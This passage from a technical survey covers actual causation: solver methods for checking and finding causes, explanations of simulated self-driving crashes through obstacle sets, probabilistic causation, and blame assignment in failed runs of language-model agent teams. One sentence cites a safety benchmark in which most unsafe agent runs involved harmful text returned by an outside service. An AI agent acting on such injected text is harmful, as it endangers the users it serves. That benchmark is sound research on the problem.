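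The researchers tried solvers for integer programs and for MaxSAT. In an integer program, whole-number variables have to satisfy a set of inequalities. MaxSAT is a form of satisfiability in which some requirements may be broken for a penalty, which here is 1 for each suspected event that changes.

The evaluation used 37 models with up to 8,207 variables and ran 224 checking queries on the larger ones. The 2019 method completed 187 queries and ran out of memory or reached a two-hour limit on the rest. The two new methods, MaxSAT and integer programming, completed all 224 in less than 100 seconds each, and MaxSAT was usually faster. In one extreme case, the old method took 113 minutes and the new ones took less than 5 seconds. The new methods also found causes made up of 2, 5 and 11 events within longer lists of suspected events in a 4,103-variable model, which took about 2 seconds with MaxSAT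 and 5 with integer programming.

### Finding a cause without a suspect

An investigator may have no suspect to start with. *From Checking to Inference* distinguishes checking, which asks whether a particular event or group is a cause, from inference, which asks for a cause of the outcome. For inference, the solver has to place every variable except the outcome in one of three categories:

- Part of the cause, if it neither obeys its equation nor keeps its actual value.
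- Held fixed, if it keeps its actual value but does not obey its equation.
- Normal, if it obeys its equation.

The solver makes as many variables normal as it can. This minimises the combined number of events in the cause and variables held fixed, and so gives the highest degree of responsibility. If several solutions tie, it returns one with the fewest events in the cause.

The program returned "Suzy's rock hit it" as the reason the bottle shattered in the story of Suzy and Billy, with Billy's miss held fixed. "Suzy threw" would have met its criteria equally well. For the two updates, the program could likewise report that team A's update crashed the service and leave out the release. That is a correct cause, but an investigator would probably know it already.

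Inference is slower than checking. The program answered 63 of 67 queries on the larger models. It took about 8 seconds for trees with around 4,000 variables and 63 seconds for the model with 8,207. The number of variables is only a rough guide to the time a solver will need, because the master-key model took longer with fewer variables. It took 280 seconds with 5,500 variables and 1,400 seconds with 6,600, and the program ran out of memory with 7,150.

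### Finding every cause

The inference program returns only one cause. Calculating every component's degree of responsibility requires the full list of causes, which also helps when choosing among possible repairs.

*Searching for Actual Causes* gives a method that finds the causes by working back from the outcome. In the story of the two updates, the method starts with CA and CB, the direct inputs to F. Changing CA while holding CB at its actual value keeps the service up, so CA = 1 is a cause. The method then changes CA's input, A, instead, while still holding CB. This also keeps the service up, so A = 1 is a cause too. The search ends there because A has no inputs in the model. Each step examines only a few variables, but the number of steps can grow quickly if the variables are densely connected.

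On the master-key model, the method found the full set of causes in 0.02 seconds with 2 suspects, 0.15 seconds with 5, and 1.23 seconds with 10, when the model has 113 variables. For the easier task of finding one smallest cause, a fast approximate version also beat the integer program from 2020 on models with up to 15 suspects, and its answers were always the right size.

Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, describe a method and prove that it finds every cause and nothing else. They present it as the first with this guarantee, although the revised version of *Searching for Actual Causes* contains a similar proof for the exact form of its own method. Their program works backwards from the outcome's absence to find every combination of values that could produce that absence. It can then test a suspected cause and contingency set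 by looking for a matching combination, instead of trying alternative values one at a time.

Storing those combinations takes a lot of memory. The program completed all 390 tests on random models with 3 to 15 variables, but ran out of memory at 16 variables on a machine with 32 gigabytes. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, so doubling the memory would make room for only about one more. In the worst case the number of tests grows as 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables that can influence the outcome, because each can be part of the cause, held fixed, or left alone. The program was still typically more than ten times as fast as brute force.

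By late 2026, then, the size of model that a solver can handle depends mostly on what the investigator asks of it.

| Task | Largest model reported | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check a suspected cause | 8,207 variables | Under 100 seconds |
| Find one cause with the highest responsibility | 8,207 variables | About a minute, but up to 23 minutes for a harder model with 6,600 |
| Find every cause in the master-key model | 113 variables | About 1 second |
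| Find every cause in random models, with proof that none is missing | 15 variables | Over ten times as fast as brute force |

The last two rows are not directly comparable. Each cause in the master-key model involves only one or two suspects, so the search is easy to divide into smaller parts. The random models have no such pattern.

### What the benchmarks leave out

*From Checking to Inference* notes that these programs have no standard set of test problems, so researchers assemble their own. The master-key model appears in the papers from 2019, 2020 and 2025, and many of the other large models are artificial. Good results on these models may not carry over to a model of a power station or a payment system.

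The solvers from 2019 and 2020 accept only yes-or-no variables. An engineer would have to reduce a response time to "too slow" or "fast enough", and the choice of threshold could affect the result. The two later methods accept variables with more values, and *Searching for Actual Causes* can also use a simulator instead of equations. But more values make the search larger, and Woydt and colleagues tested their program only on yes-or-no models.

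All these programs also require models without cycles. Time stamps remove the cycles, but even the earlier example of 10 variables over 1,000 steps would be larger than any model in these tests.

The reported times also exclude the work of building the model. One model in the 2020 tests uses 95 factors to describe the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. Each query about it took the solvers less than a second, but someone first had to choose the factors and decide how each depended on the others. A solver cannot correct a mistake in the model. For example, given the coarse model of the two updates, it would still report a joint cause.

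*Searching for Actual Causes* used 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables to test how its exact method is affected by errors in the diagram of which variables influence which. With a correct diagram, the method found the right set of causes in every model. When the researchers removed up to one input per variable, it did so in only 40% of the models, and when they removed up to two, in 14%. Adding one or two false inputs per variable caused no errors, but roughly doubled the number of times the program had to evaluate the model. When an engineer is unsure whether one component influences another, including the link is therefore safer than omitting it.

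## Explaining crashes of simulated self-driving cars

A satisfiability solver can check a cause only after someone has written the equations. When a neural network controls a self-driving car, nobody can write them in a useful form. The network has many learned weights, and no single weight stands for an event such as the car steering too late. The supplier may also keep the network secret.

A simulator can take the place of the equations. To make an intervention, an analyst changes something in the scene, runs the simulation again and checks whether the car still crashes. This works only if the same scene always leads to the same run, which researchers who use the approach generally assume.

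In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) used a simulator to look for causes in the controller's own behaviour. In their test, an underpowered car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill within 110 time steps, which it can do only by first climbing the opposite slope to gain speed. They divided the possible combinations of position and velocity into 252 cells and built the variables of the causal model from the controller's output in each cell. They then tried random alternative outputs until the car succeeded, and restored the original outputs one step at a time for as long as it kept succeeding.

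Lu and colleagues found that the controller's outputs in 153 of the 252 cells were a cause of the failure. Changing these outputs got the car up the hill, but a list of 153 cells is more useful for repairing the controller than for explaining the failure. They tested the repair from only one starting state and acknowledge that it may fail from others. Their method can also miss a smaller cause if finding it requires restoring two outputs together.

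*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2024) presents another way to find causes of safety violations in systems where software controls physical machinery. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 method that analyses the trajectories of such systems. In the 2026 paper's own method, the analyst leaves the controller unchanged and looks for the obstacles on the road that explain a crash.

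### Obstacles as variables

The car drives along a track in LiteRacer, an open-source simulator. A lidar, which measures distances with a laser, scans the track ahead, and the network uses the scans to set the acceleration and steering. Its designers trained it to reach the end of the track without hitting any of the round obstacles in the way. After a crash in a scene with n obstacles, the causal model has these variables:

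- V1 to Vn, where Vi is 1 if obstacle i is in its original place and 0 if the analyst has removed it.
- O, which is 1 if the run ends in the same type of crash as the original and 0 otherwise.

There are two contexts. In u1 every obstacle is present, as in the original scene, and in u0 the track is empty.

The model has only two layers, because removing one obstacle does not move the others. Elimelech and colleagues adapted it from work on image classifiers. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024), the variables determine which pixels of a picture are visible, and hiding one pixel does not change any other. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that produces the same classification when all the others are hidden.

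Similarly, a set S of obstacles is a sufficient explanation of a crash if

1. (M, u0) ⊨ [S set to 1](O = 1), meaning that the obstacles in S reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track, and
2. no smaller set taken from S does so.

A crash can have several sufficient explanations, each of which is a minimal sufficient set. According to *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), a more general definition of explanation reduces to this kind of set when a model has two layers and independent inputs. A sufficient explanation is more like a minimal cut set in a fault tree than a cause under the 2015 definition.

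### Three corrections

Elimelech and colleagues show that the method for explaining image classifiers can produce wrong explanations when applied unchanged to driving, so they make three corrections to it.

The analysis keeps the shape of the track fixed. The simulator places obstacles relative to the track, so bending the track would move every obstacle, and the inputs would no longer be independent. The new run would also take place on a different road, where a crash would arguably be a different type of failure, so an analyst could end up explaining a crash that never happened. A track also has no neutral setting that corresponds to removing an obstacle. Because the track is fixed, it can never be a cause, just as the power supply could not be a cause of the outage in the two-updates model. If a bend is too sharp for the car, the explanation will still list only obstacles.

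They also allow explanations to include only obstacles that the lidar detected in the original run. Unlike a classifier, which receives the whole picture at once, a car detects its surroundings gradually, and a crash ends the run. Without this rule, an explanation could include obstacles further along the track that had no influence on the car. The undetected obstacles stay in the model, however, because they can still prevent a set from being an explanation. If other obstacles were removed, the car might take a path that leads to one of them. Time-stamped variables would represent this process more accurately, but the search would require much more computation.

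The last correction concerns the type of crash. In one scene, the car still crashes after the analyst removes the second obstacle, but in a different place. If the outcome were just "the car crashes", the remaining obstacles would count as an explanation of the first crash, although they produce a different one. Comparing whole trajectories would be too strict, because even a tiny change to the scene can alter the path slightly, so hardly any smaller set of obstacles would reproduce the outcome.

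Elimelech and colleagues therefore classify crashes by which obstacle the car hits. The analyst's choice of classification affects the explanation, just as the wording of the outcome did in the example of the forest that burned in June. Under this classification, every explanation includes the obstacle that the car hits, since the car cannot hit an obstacle that isn't there.

### Searching with a limited number of runs

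The simplest way to find a smallest explanation is to run the simulation with every possible subset of the detected obstacles. Each extra obstacle doubles the number of runs. Elimelech and colleagues also propose a guided search:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles, running the simulation once for each group.
2. Keep the groups whose removal changed the type of crash, and discard any that contains a smaller such group.
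3. Give each obstacle a degree of responsibility of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest remaining group that includes it, or 0 if no group does.
4. Starting with an empty track, add the obstacles in order of responsibility until the original crash happens again.
5. Optionally, try every subset of the obstacles added in step 4 to find a smaller explanation.

They tested both methods on 32 crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. The table gives medians, and the guided search includes step 5.

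| Obstacles | Size of explanation | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided (100 samples) | Runs, guided (200 samples) | Runs, guided (300 samples) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

Both methods found explanations of the same median size. When there were 15 obstacles, the guided search with 200 samples took 399 runs, about a third as many as the exhaustive search. Without step 5, the guided search took 207 runs, but its explanations had a median of 7.5 obstacles instead of 3.

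With 100 samples and 15 obstacles, guidance made the search slower, because the search still needed 1,161 runs after the sampling, almost exactly as many as trying every subset. The ranking was so poor that step 4 added a median of 9.5 obstacles, and step 5 then had to search all their subsets. With 6 obstacles, guidance could not have helped, because the sampling alone took more than the 64 runs needed to try every subset.

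The exhaustive search is a weak baseline, though, because it tries every subset even after it has found an explanation. A search that started with the smallest sets could stop at the first explanation it found. For a crash with 11 detected obstacles and an explanation of three, that would take at most 1 + 11 + 55 + 165 = 232 runs, compared with 2,048 for every subset. The guided search's advantage at 15 obstacles might therefore shrink or disappear when compared with such a search.

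### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

A sufficient explanation helps an engineer reproduce a crash, but removing one of the obstacles it lists might not prevent the crash. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to make the car hit obstacle 6. If only obstacle 3 is removed from the full scene, the car still crashes, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both obstacles 1 and 3 prevents the crash, though those two alone would not reproduce it.

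A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. It is a cause under the 2015 definition that needs no contingency set, because the other obstacles do not depend on the ones removed and so do not have to be held at their actual values. The definition therefore reduces to the but-for test applied to groups of obstacles.

Obstacles 1 and 3 are therefore a joint cause, like the two faulty updates in the coarse model with F = A OR B. But this may be a case of pre-emption. Suppose obstacle 1 made the car swerve towards obstacle 6, and obstacle 3 would have done so only if obstacle 1 had been missing. Intuitively, obstacle 1 was a cause of the crash and obstacle 3 was not. To show this, an analyst would have to hold fixed a fact about the run, such as "the car did not swerve at obstacle 3". The simulator records the whole trajectory,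 but the two-layer model has no variables for what happens along it.

In a fault tree with only AND and OR gates, the minimal cut sets determine the causes, but Yaacov and colleagues stress that for a car, one kind of explanation does not determine the other. An extra obstacle can prevent a crash by making the car take another path, whereas an extra component failure in such a tree can never prevent the system from failing.

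They tested a guided search for necessary explanations on 15 types of track, 12 in the LiteRacer simulator and three in MetaDrive. The scenes had 15 to 19 obstacles. Removing the obstacle that the car hit would have been a trivial answer, so they kept it in place. This time the exhaustive search started with the smallest sets and stopped at the first success. The guided search still took fewer runs on average in all 75 combinations of track type and number of obstacles. The saving ranged from large (97 runs instead of 447) to slight (324 instead of 340).

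Knowing which obstacles matter also helps find a similar scene where the crash does not happen. On MetaDrive's straight road with 15 obstacles and a budget of 100 runs, moving only the obstacles in a necessary explanation found such a scene for 75% of crashes. Random changes did so for 40%, and DeCaF, an existing method that learns from earlier runs, for 35%. In LiteRacer, random changes always worked too, so the main benefit there was that the new scene stayed closer to the original. Under the definition of O, however, a run also counts as avoiding the crash if the car hits a different obstacle, so an engineer who wants a safe run has to check for that separately.

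### How far an obstacle has to move

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change when moving it slightly might have been enough. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, replace the present-or-absent variables with two coordinates for each obstacle, which can also take the value "absent". The analyst chooses a measure d of the distance between two scenes. A group of obstacles, together with new positions for them, is a distance-weighted cause if:

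1. The obstacles were in their original positions and the crash occurred.
2. Moving them to the new positions, with everything else left alone, changes the outcome.
3. No change confined to the same obstacles, or to some of them, achieves this at a smaller distance.

An obstacle's distance-weighted responsibility is

1/(1 + d),

where d is the distance from the original scene to the nearest distance-weighted cause that includes the obstacle. If there is no such cause, the responsibility is 0. The score is close to 1 for an obstacle that only needs a nudge and falls towards 0 as the necessary change gets larger.

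In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have changed the outcome, so all five have degree 1 under the old measure. The only sufficient explanation of the crash consists of obstacles 7, 8 and 9. Yaacov and colleagues estimated the new scores from 200 random samples, using straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

| Obstacle | Part of the sufficient explanation | Old measure | Distance-weighted measure |
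| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No | 1 | 0.36 |
| 5 | No | 1 | 0.38 |
| 7 | Yes | 1 | 0.55 |
| 8 | Yes | 1 | 0.90 |
| 9 | Yes | 1 | 0.66 |

A score of 0.90 corresponds to a distance of about 0.11, and a score of 0.36 to about 1.78. The three obstacles in the explanation now come first, so a search that adds obstacles in this order would reproduce the crash after adding three. The order of the five obstacles would be arbitrary under the old measure.

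In the same crash, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are sufficient only in a weak sense. They are enough to produce the crash on an otherwise empty track, but if an analyst removes only obstacle 0 from the original scene, the crash does not happen, even though all three are still there. Halpern's definition of a sufficient cause would exclude them because it requires the outcome in every context. Elimelech and colleagues suggest using sufficient explanations to generate new examples of rare failures. This can work, but the engineer has to run each new scene to see whether the crash recurs.

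Yaacov and colleagues describe the old measure as the special case of the new definition in which distance is the number of variables changed. The ranking would be the same, but the scores would differ, since a variable that makes the difference by itself would score 1/2 instead of 1. The new definition also allows cases with no nearest cause. If moving an obstacle by any amount over 10 centimetres prevents the crash, but moving it by exactly 10 does not, then for every move that works there is a shorter one that also works. Temporal causality had the same problem with infinite traces. The sampling method avoids it in practice because it only compares a finite number of scenes.

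### Tests of the new measure

Yaacov and colleagues compared the two measures on 15 track types in LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 100 crashes for each. The scenes had 10 to 14 obstacles, and the car detected all of them. With the same number of samples (50 or 100), the distance-based search consistently needed fewer runs, often far fewer, to find a sufficient explanation.

They also computed every sufficient explanation of each crash, then went down each ranking and recorded what fraction of them was complete at each point. A score between 0 and 1 summarises how early in the ranking the explanations were completed. The distance-weighted ranking had the higher score in 74 of the 75 combinations of track type and number of obstacles, and tied in the other. In the most extreme case, a short, narrow, winding track with 12 obstacles, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.45.

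The ranking uses responsibility, which measures whether changing an obstacle would have prevented the crash, whereas the search looks for obstacles that are enough to reproduce it. Yaacov and colleagues say they used necessity for the ranking mostly for practical reasons. Crashes are rare among randomly changed scenes, so the samples contain many examples of a crash disappearing and few of it persisting. If the ranking is wrong, the search takes longer but still returns a valid explanation, because in the worst case it adds every obstacle and reproduces the original scene.

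The scores are less reliable for judging which obstacles mattered. With 14 obstacles there are over 16,000 groups that an analyst could move, each to any number of positions, but the search may sample only 50 scenes. An obstacle that belongs to a cause will score 0 if none of the samples reveals its role. An irrelevant obstacle can score above 0 if the search happened to move it together with one that mattered.

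The scores also depend on the choice of distance. If the analyst measures an obstacle's position as a fraction of the track's width and length, moving it halfway across the road counts as much as moving it half the length of the track. Yaacov and colleagues also tried the Chamfer distance, which matches each obstacle with the nearest one in the other scene and averages the distances. If two identical obstacles swap places, the Chamfer distance is zero because the road looks the same, but the Euclidean distance counts both moves. The new measure kept its overall advantage with either distance, but the choice of distance can still change the answer for a particular case, as in Parreaux and colleagues' example of the driver who took exit B.

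### What the obstacles cannot explain

None of these explanations covers what happened inside the controller. An engineer who knows that obstacles 7, 8 and 9 reproduce a crash still does not know whether the network misjudged a gap, steered too late, or had no way through. The controller is the same in every run and is not a variable, so it cannot be a cause, even if a better one would have driven past all three obstacles. An investigator could test whether another controller would avoid the crash by running it in the same scene. Lu and colleagues treat the controller's outputs as variables, but they do not analyse its internal workings either.

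Real traffic would also break the assumption that the inputs are independent. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) warns that even the pixels in an image may be causally connected, and that existing methods of explanation ignore this. The connection is obvious in traffic, because if an analyst removes one car, the car behind it may speed up or change lanes. The analyst would then have to decide whether to hold the car behind on its actual path or let it react, and the contingency set would matter again.

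## Systems that behave by chance, including language-model agents

Halpern and Pearl's definition assumes that the context fixes everything that happens, so the question "would the failure still have occurred?" has one answer for each intervention. In a system that behaves partly by chance, it may have several. Suppose the service crashes after team A releases an update, and engineers rebuild it in a test environment, where it crashes in 90% of runs with the update and 30% of runs without it. An engineer who does one run without the update and sees no crash will conclude by the but-for test that the update caused the original crash, while a colleague whose single run crashes will conclude that it did not. Two engineers who each rely on one such run will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

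More reruns would measure the 30% more accurately, but they would not show what would have happened on that particular night.

### Hidden values and real chance

A system's behaviour may vary because of something hidden but fixed, such as the order in which requests arrived or the seed of a random-number generator. Halpern suggests treating all chance this way, by moving it into the exogenous variables and giving them a probability distribution (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025, *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*). Each context then fixes the outcome as before, and the only uncertainty is which context was the actual one.

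Even then, the two crash rates don't determine the answer. Suppose the hidden value is a number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and the service with the update crashes for numbers 1 to 9. The table shows two ways the service might behave without the update. Since the service did crash, the number that night was from 1 to 9.

| Numbers that crash the service without the update | Numbers for which the update made the difference | Probability that the update was a but-for cause |
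| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 to 9 | 6/9 = 67% |
| 8, 9, 10 | 1 to 7 | 7/9 = 78% |

The crash rates are 90% and 30% in both rows, so to tell them apart an engineer has to hold the hidden number fixed and run the service with and without the update.

If the process is truly random, there is no number to hold fixed. Nothing that night determined what would have happened without the update, so we can say only that a crash would have had a probability of 30%.

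### Possible values instead of fixed ones

The vast majority of work on actual causation concerns deterministic systems, according to *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024). One exception is *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025), which lets an equation return a set of possible values instead of a single one. For the update, the equation would allow F to be 0 or 1 whether A is 0 or 1.

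A causal model of a system that behaves by chance needs a rule for what stays the same after an intervention. Under Beckers's rule, a variable keeps its actual value if all its inputs keep theirs. If an input changes, the variable can take any value its equation allows. An outcome depends on an event if, without the event, the outcome *might* not have occurred. For example, if a service crashed with an update and might have stayed up without it, the crash depends on the update.

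To handle pre-emption, Beckers simplifies the model by removing arrows from the diagram of which variables influence which. If an analyst removes the arrow from one variable to another, the second variable's equation must allow every value that the missing input could have produced. The analyst may remove the arrow only if the second variable's remaining inputs, at their actual values, still guarantee its actual value, and if no indirect path remains between the two variables. An event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in the original model or in some simplification.

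In the story of the two updates, F = CA OR CB. CA = 1 guarantees that the service is down, so the analyst may remove the arrow from CB to F. Under the new equation, F is 1 if CA is 1, and otherwise may be 0 or 1. If team A had released nothing, CA would have been 0 and the service might have stayed up, so team A's release is a cause. For team B, the analyst may remove only the arrows from B to CB and from CB to F. F does not depend on B in the original model, and removing either arrow cuts the only path from B to F, so team B's release is not a cause.

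Beckers's new definition uses no contingency set. The 2015 definition holds CB at 0 in a world where CB's equation gives 1, whereas Beckers ignores CB and lets F vary. He justifies his definition by its use in learning and communicating a causal model rather than by intuitions about examples. Even so, it almost always gives the same results as his 2021 definition. One exception is a version of the rock-throwing story in which Suzy does not throw and Billy breaks the bottle. Under the 2021 definition, her not throwing becomes a cause once the model includes a variable for her accuracy, but the new definition avoids this.

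Because the models contain no probabilities, "might" is too broad a condition. The update would still count as a cause if the service crashed 99.9% of the time without it. A patch that reduces the chance of a crash from 90% to 30% would also count as a cause if the service crashed anyway, because the service might have stayed up without the patch. Beckers plans a probabilistic version, which could distinguish a step that raised the risk from one that lowered it.

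### Comparing probabilities

Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, had already brought probabilities into the definition. Rafieioskouei and colleagues apply his version to systems that they describe by a set of states and the probability of moving from each state to the next. Roughly, an event is a cause of a failure if:

1. With some probability above 0, the event occurs and the failure follows.
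2. In every alternative in which the event does not occur and the variables in W behave as they actually did, the failure has a lower probability.

They illustrate this with the underpowered car that has to climb out of a valley. From the start, noise takes the car to one of two states with equal probability. In the first it is at position 0.3, moving slowly and accelerating. The probability that it passes through this state and then fails is

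0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.345.

The probability that it fails without passing through this state is 0.5 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15. Since 0.345 is greater than 0.15, the first state is a cause of failure, with W empty.

Both figures include the chance of reaching or avoiding the state, so this comparison can fail to identify a rare state as a cause even when it makes failure much more likely. Suppose a car enters some state in 1% of runs and always fails from there, but fails in only 5% of its other runs. The probability of entering the state and failing is 0.01, and the probability of avoiding it and failing is 0.0495, so the state does not count as a cause under this comparison.

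The formula the program checks also differs from this calculation. It adds up the probability of reaching the suspected state as long as failure is still *possible* from there, which gives 0.5 in the example. Under that formula, a state from which the car rarely fails could count as a cause simply because the car often reaches it.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues search for causes with a satisfiability solver that can also handle arithmetic. The search is slow on large models, so the program first groups similar states. A suspected cause passes if the lowest possible probability of failure with it is greater than the highest possible probability without it. Any cause that passes also holds in the full model. If none passes, the program splits one of the groups and tries again. The table gives times for the largest model in each case study, using the faster of two rules for choosing which group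 to split.

| System | States | Without grouping | With grouping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car in a valley | 27,547 | 18 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Lunar lander | 47,915 | 39 seconds | 10 seconds |
| F-16 autopilot, reaching a set speed | 13,842 | 9,582 seconds | 396 seconds |
| F-16 autopilot, reaching a set altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 seconds | 320 seconds |

Grouping sometimes slowed the search on small models. The number of states accounts for only part of the difficulty, because the F-16 models have longer sequences of states and fewer branches.

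In one F-16 run, the aircraft has to climb from 1,000 to 1,400 feet. The program identifies a state at 1,293 feet as a cause, because the aircraft has climbed so fast that the autopilot's correction always exceeds the G-force limit. From a similar state at 1,241 feet, the probability of failure is only 0.19. The original simulators were deterministic, and the researchers added noise with randomly chosen probabilities. The case studies therefore show that the search works on models of this size, but they do not show how often turbulence would put a real aircraft in such a state.

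*Robot pouring* applies Fenton-Glynn's definition to a physical task, using neural networks to estimate the probabilities. The method identifies why a robot spilled what it was pouring, then uses the explanation to choose settings that would prevent the spill.

### The decisive step

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action, such as running a web search or sending a message to another agent. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. When several agents fail at a shared task, a developer wants to know which agent went wrong and at which step.

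Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the criterion that most later work uses. In a failed run, a step is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. If several steps are decisive, they attribute the failure to the earliest one. This is the but-for test applied to one step at a time, with no contingency set.

The usual problem with that test therefore returns. Suppose a customer asks a team of agents for the total price of an order, including tax. At step 2, a search agent uses last year's price list. At step 5, a calculation agent forgets the tax. Let E1 and E2 be 1 if the first and second errors occur, so that the answer is wrong if

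F = E1 OR E2.

Correcting only step 2 gives a total with the right prices but no tax, and correcting only step 5 gives a total with tax but the wrong prices. Neither correction alone produces the right total, so neither step is decisive. Because the criterion assigns blame to the earliest decisive step, it assigns none here.

This assumes that the calculation agent still forgets the tax after someone corrects step 2. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means correcting later mistakes too, step 2 is decisive, but so is almost any other mistake, including a harmless one at step 1, because correcting it would remove all later mistakes. *DeFA* (2026) instead lets the run continue from the corrected state, so whether step 2 is decisive depends on whether the calculation agent repeats its error.

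The Halpern-Pearl definition does better on this run, which has the same equation as the coarse model of the two updates. Each error is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions. Under the 2015 version the two errors are a joint cause, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

When no single correction is enough to prevent the failure, *DCFA* (2026) attributes it to the step whose correction reduces it most. This could work if the customer cares how far the total is from the right price. If the total counts only as right or wrong, neither correction alone reduces the failure, so the two steps tie.

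### Reading the log or running it again

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the decisive steps, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automated method for identifying the agent responsible was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. By February 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues had raised the accuracy for steps to 29% on hand-built systems and 52% on automatically generated ones (*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, 2026).

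These methods define a cause by what would have happened if a step had been corrected, but they identify it by having a language model read the log. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) state in *Who Broke the System?* that their method does not correct the step and rerun the system. They argue that changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and coordination, so conclusions from reruns can be unstable.

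Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, accepts that instability and measures it. For each step, the program keeps the earlier actions fixed, has the same model choose that step again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and reports how much the proportion of bad outcomes changes, with a confidence interval.

Rerunning an early step also reruns every later one. Suppose a three-step run failed, only step 2 matters, and the agent gets that step wrong 40% of the time. Rerunning from either step 1 or step 2 reduces the failure rate from 100% to 40%, although step 1 is irrelevant. Rerunning from step 3 leaves it at 100%. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose rerun still makes a clear difference, which he calls the point of commitment.

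His program also computes Shapley values, which divide an effect among several contributors. Each step's share is how much the chance of failure rises when the program fixes that step at its actual action, averaged over every order in which the steps could be fixed. Shah tested this on an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. The shares added up to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

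The correct value is 0.91 if each step goes wrong 30% of the time on a rerun. The table uses the same rate to compare Shah's example with the order that has two errors, either of which is enough to cause the failure.

| Steps rerun | Failures if both errors are needed | Failures if either error is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Second only | 30% | 100% |
| First and second | 9% | 51% |

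In the right-hand column, rerunning the second step never helps, because the first error remains. The point of commitment is therefore the search agent's step, and the calculation agent is not blamed. The Shapley values are 0.245 each, which agrees with the equal degrees of responsibility under the 2015 definition.

The method reruns a step rather than correcting it, so it finds no effect when an agent makes the same mistake every time, even though a correct action would have prevented the failure. Shah validated the method only on artificial models with known causes, and his demonstrations use simulated tools. He cites Pearl's work on interventions but not the Halpern-Pearl definition, so the method's link to that definition is only a resemblance.

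### Restoring the state of a run

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the state the original run had reached. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this with 24 intermediate states of a simulated task in which tool calls fail at random. They saved each state, restored it five times and let a fixed program finish the task, with no language model involved.

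| | Tool calls fail 5% of the time | Tool calls fail 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States where the five copies disagreed with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| States where the restored run differed from the original | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after also restoring the random-number generator's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved files were identical, but they omitted the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers, which was a hidden but fixed part of the context. Comparing the copies with one another could not reveal the error, because they all started from the same wrong position. The final grade could not reveal it either, because the program kept retrying failed calls and the grade never changed as a result.

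Restoring the context may be impossible when the model runs on an outside company's server. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent the same requests to such a model with the same seed, and it reproduced none of its four earlier answers. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 of its earlier answers. They conclude that an investigator should show either that restored runs match the original exactly or that restored and original runs, repeated many times, have the same range of outcomes.

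Pakhomov and Nijkamp also argue that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should test the claim by changing that part of the history and continuing the run. Two language models reviewed notes on 41 papers about agent failures. One found only one paper that restored a running state and continued with the same agent, and the other found three. Counting what precedes failures can mislead. In one safety benchmark, 84.9% of unsafe runs involved harmful text returned by an outside service, but the benchmark's designers had put the text there in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite none of Halpern and Pearl's work on actual causation, so here too the argument only resembles that work.

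### Failures that no agent caused

Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, cites Halpern's 2016 book and Chockler and Halpern's work on responsibility. He studies agents that handle payment problems while messages between financial systems arrive late, twice or not at all. In one case, an agent closes an order because it never received the message confirming the customer's payment. If the causal model's only variables are the agent's steps, the lost message cannot be a cause.

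Sharma tested several methods on 545 episodes with known causes. In 70 of them, either of two faulty messages was enough to cause the loss.

| Method | One fault | Both faults needed | Either fault enough | Agent at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the agent's steps only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Find the smallest set of messages to repair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

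The first method attributed to the agents $114,383.40 of losses that faulty messages had caused. The third method needed an average of 2.3 reruns per episode, compared with 280.1 for Shapley values.

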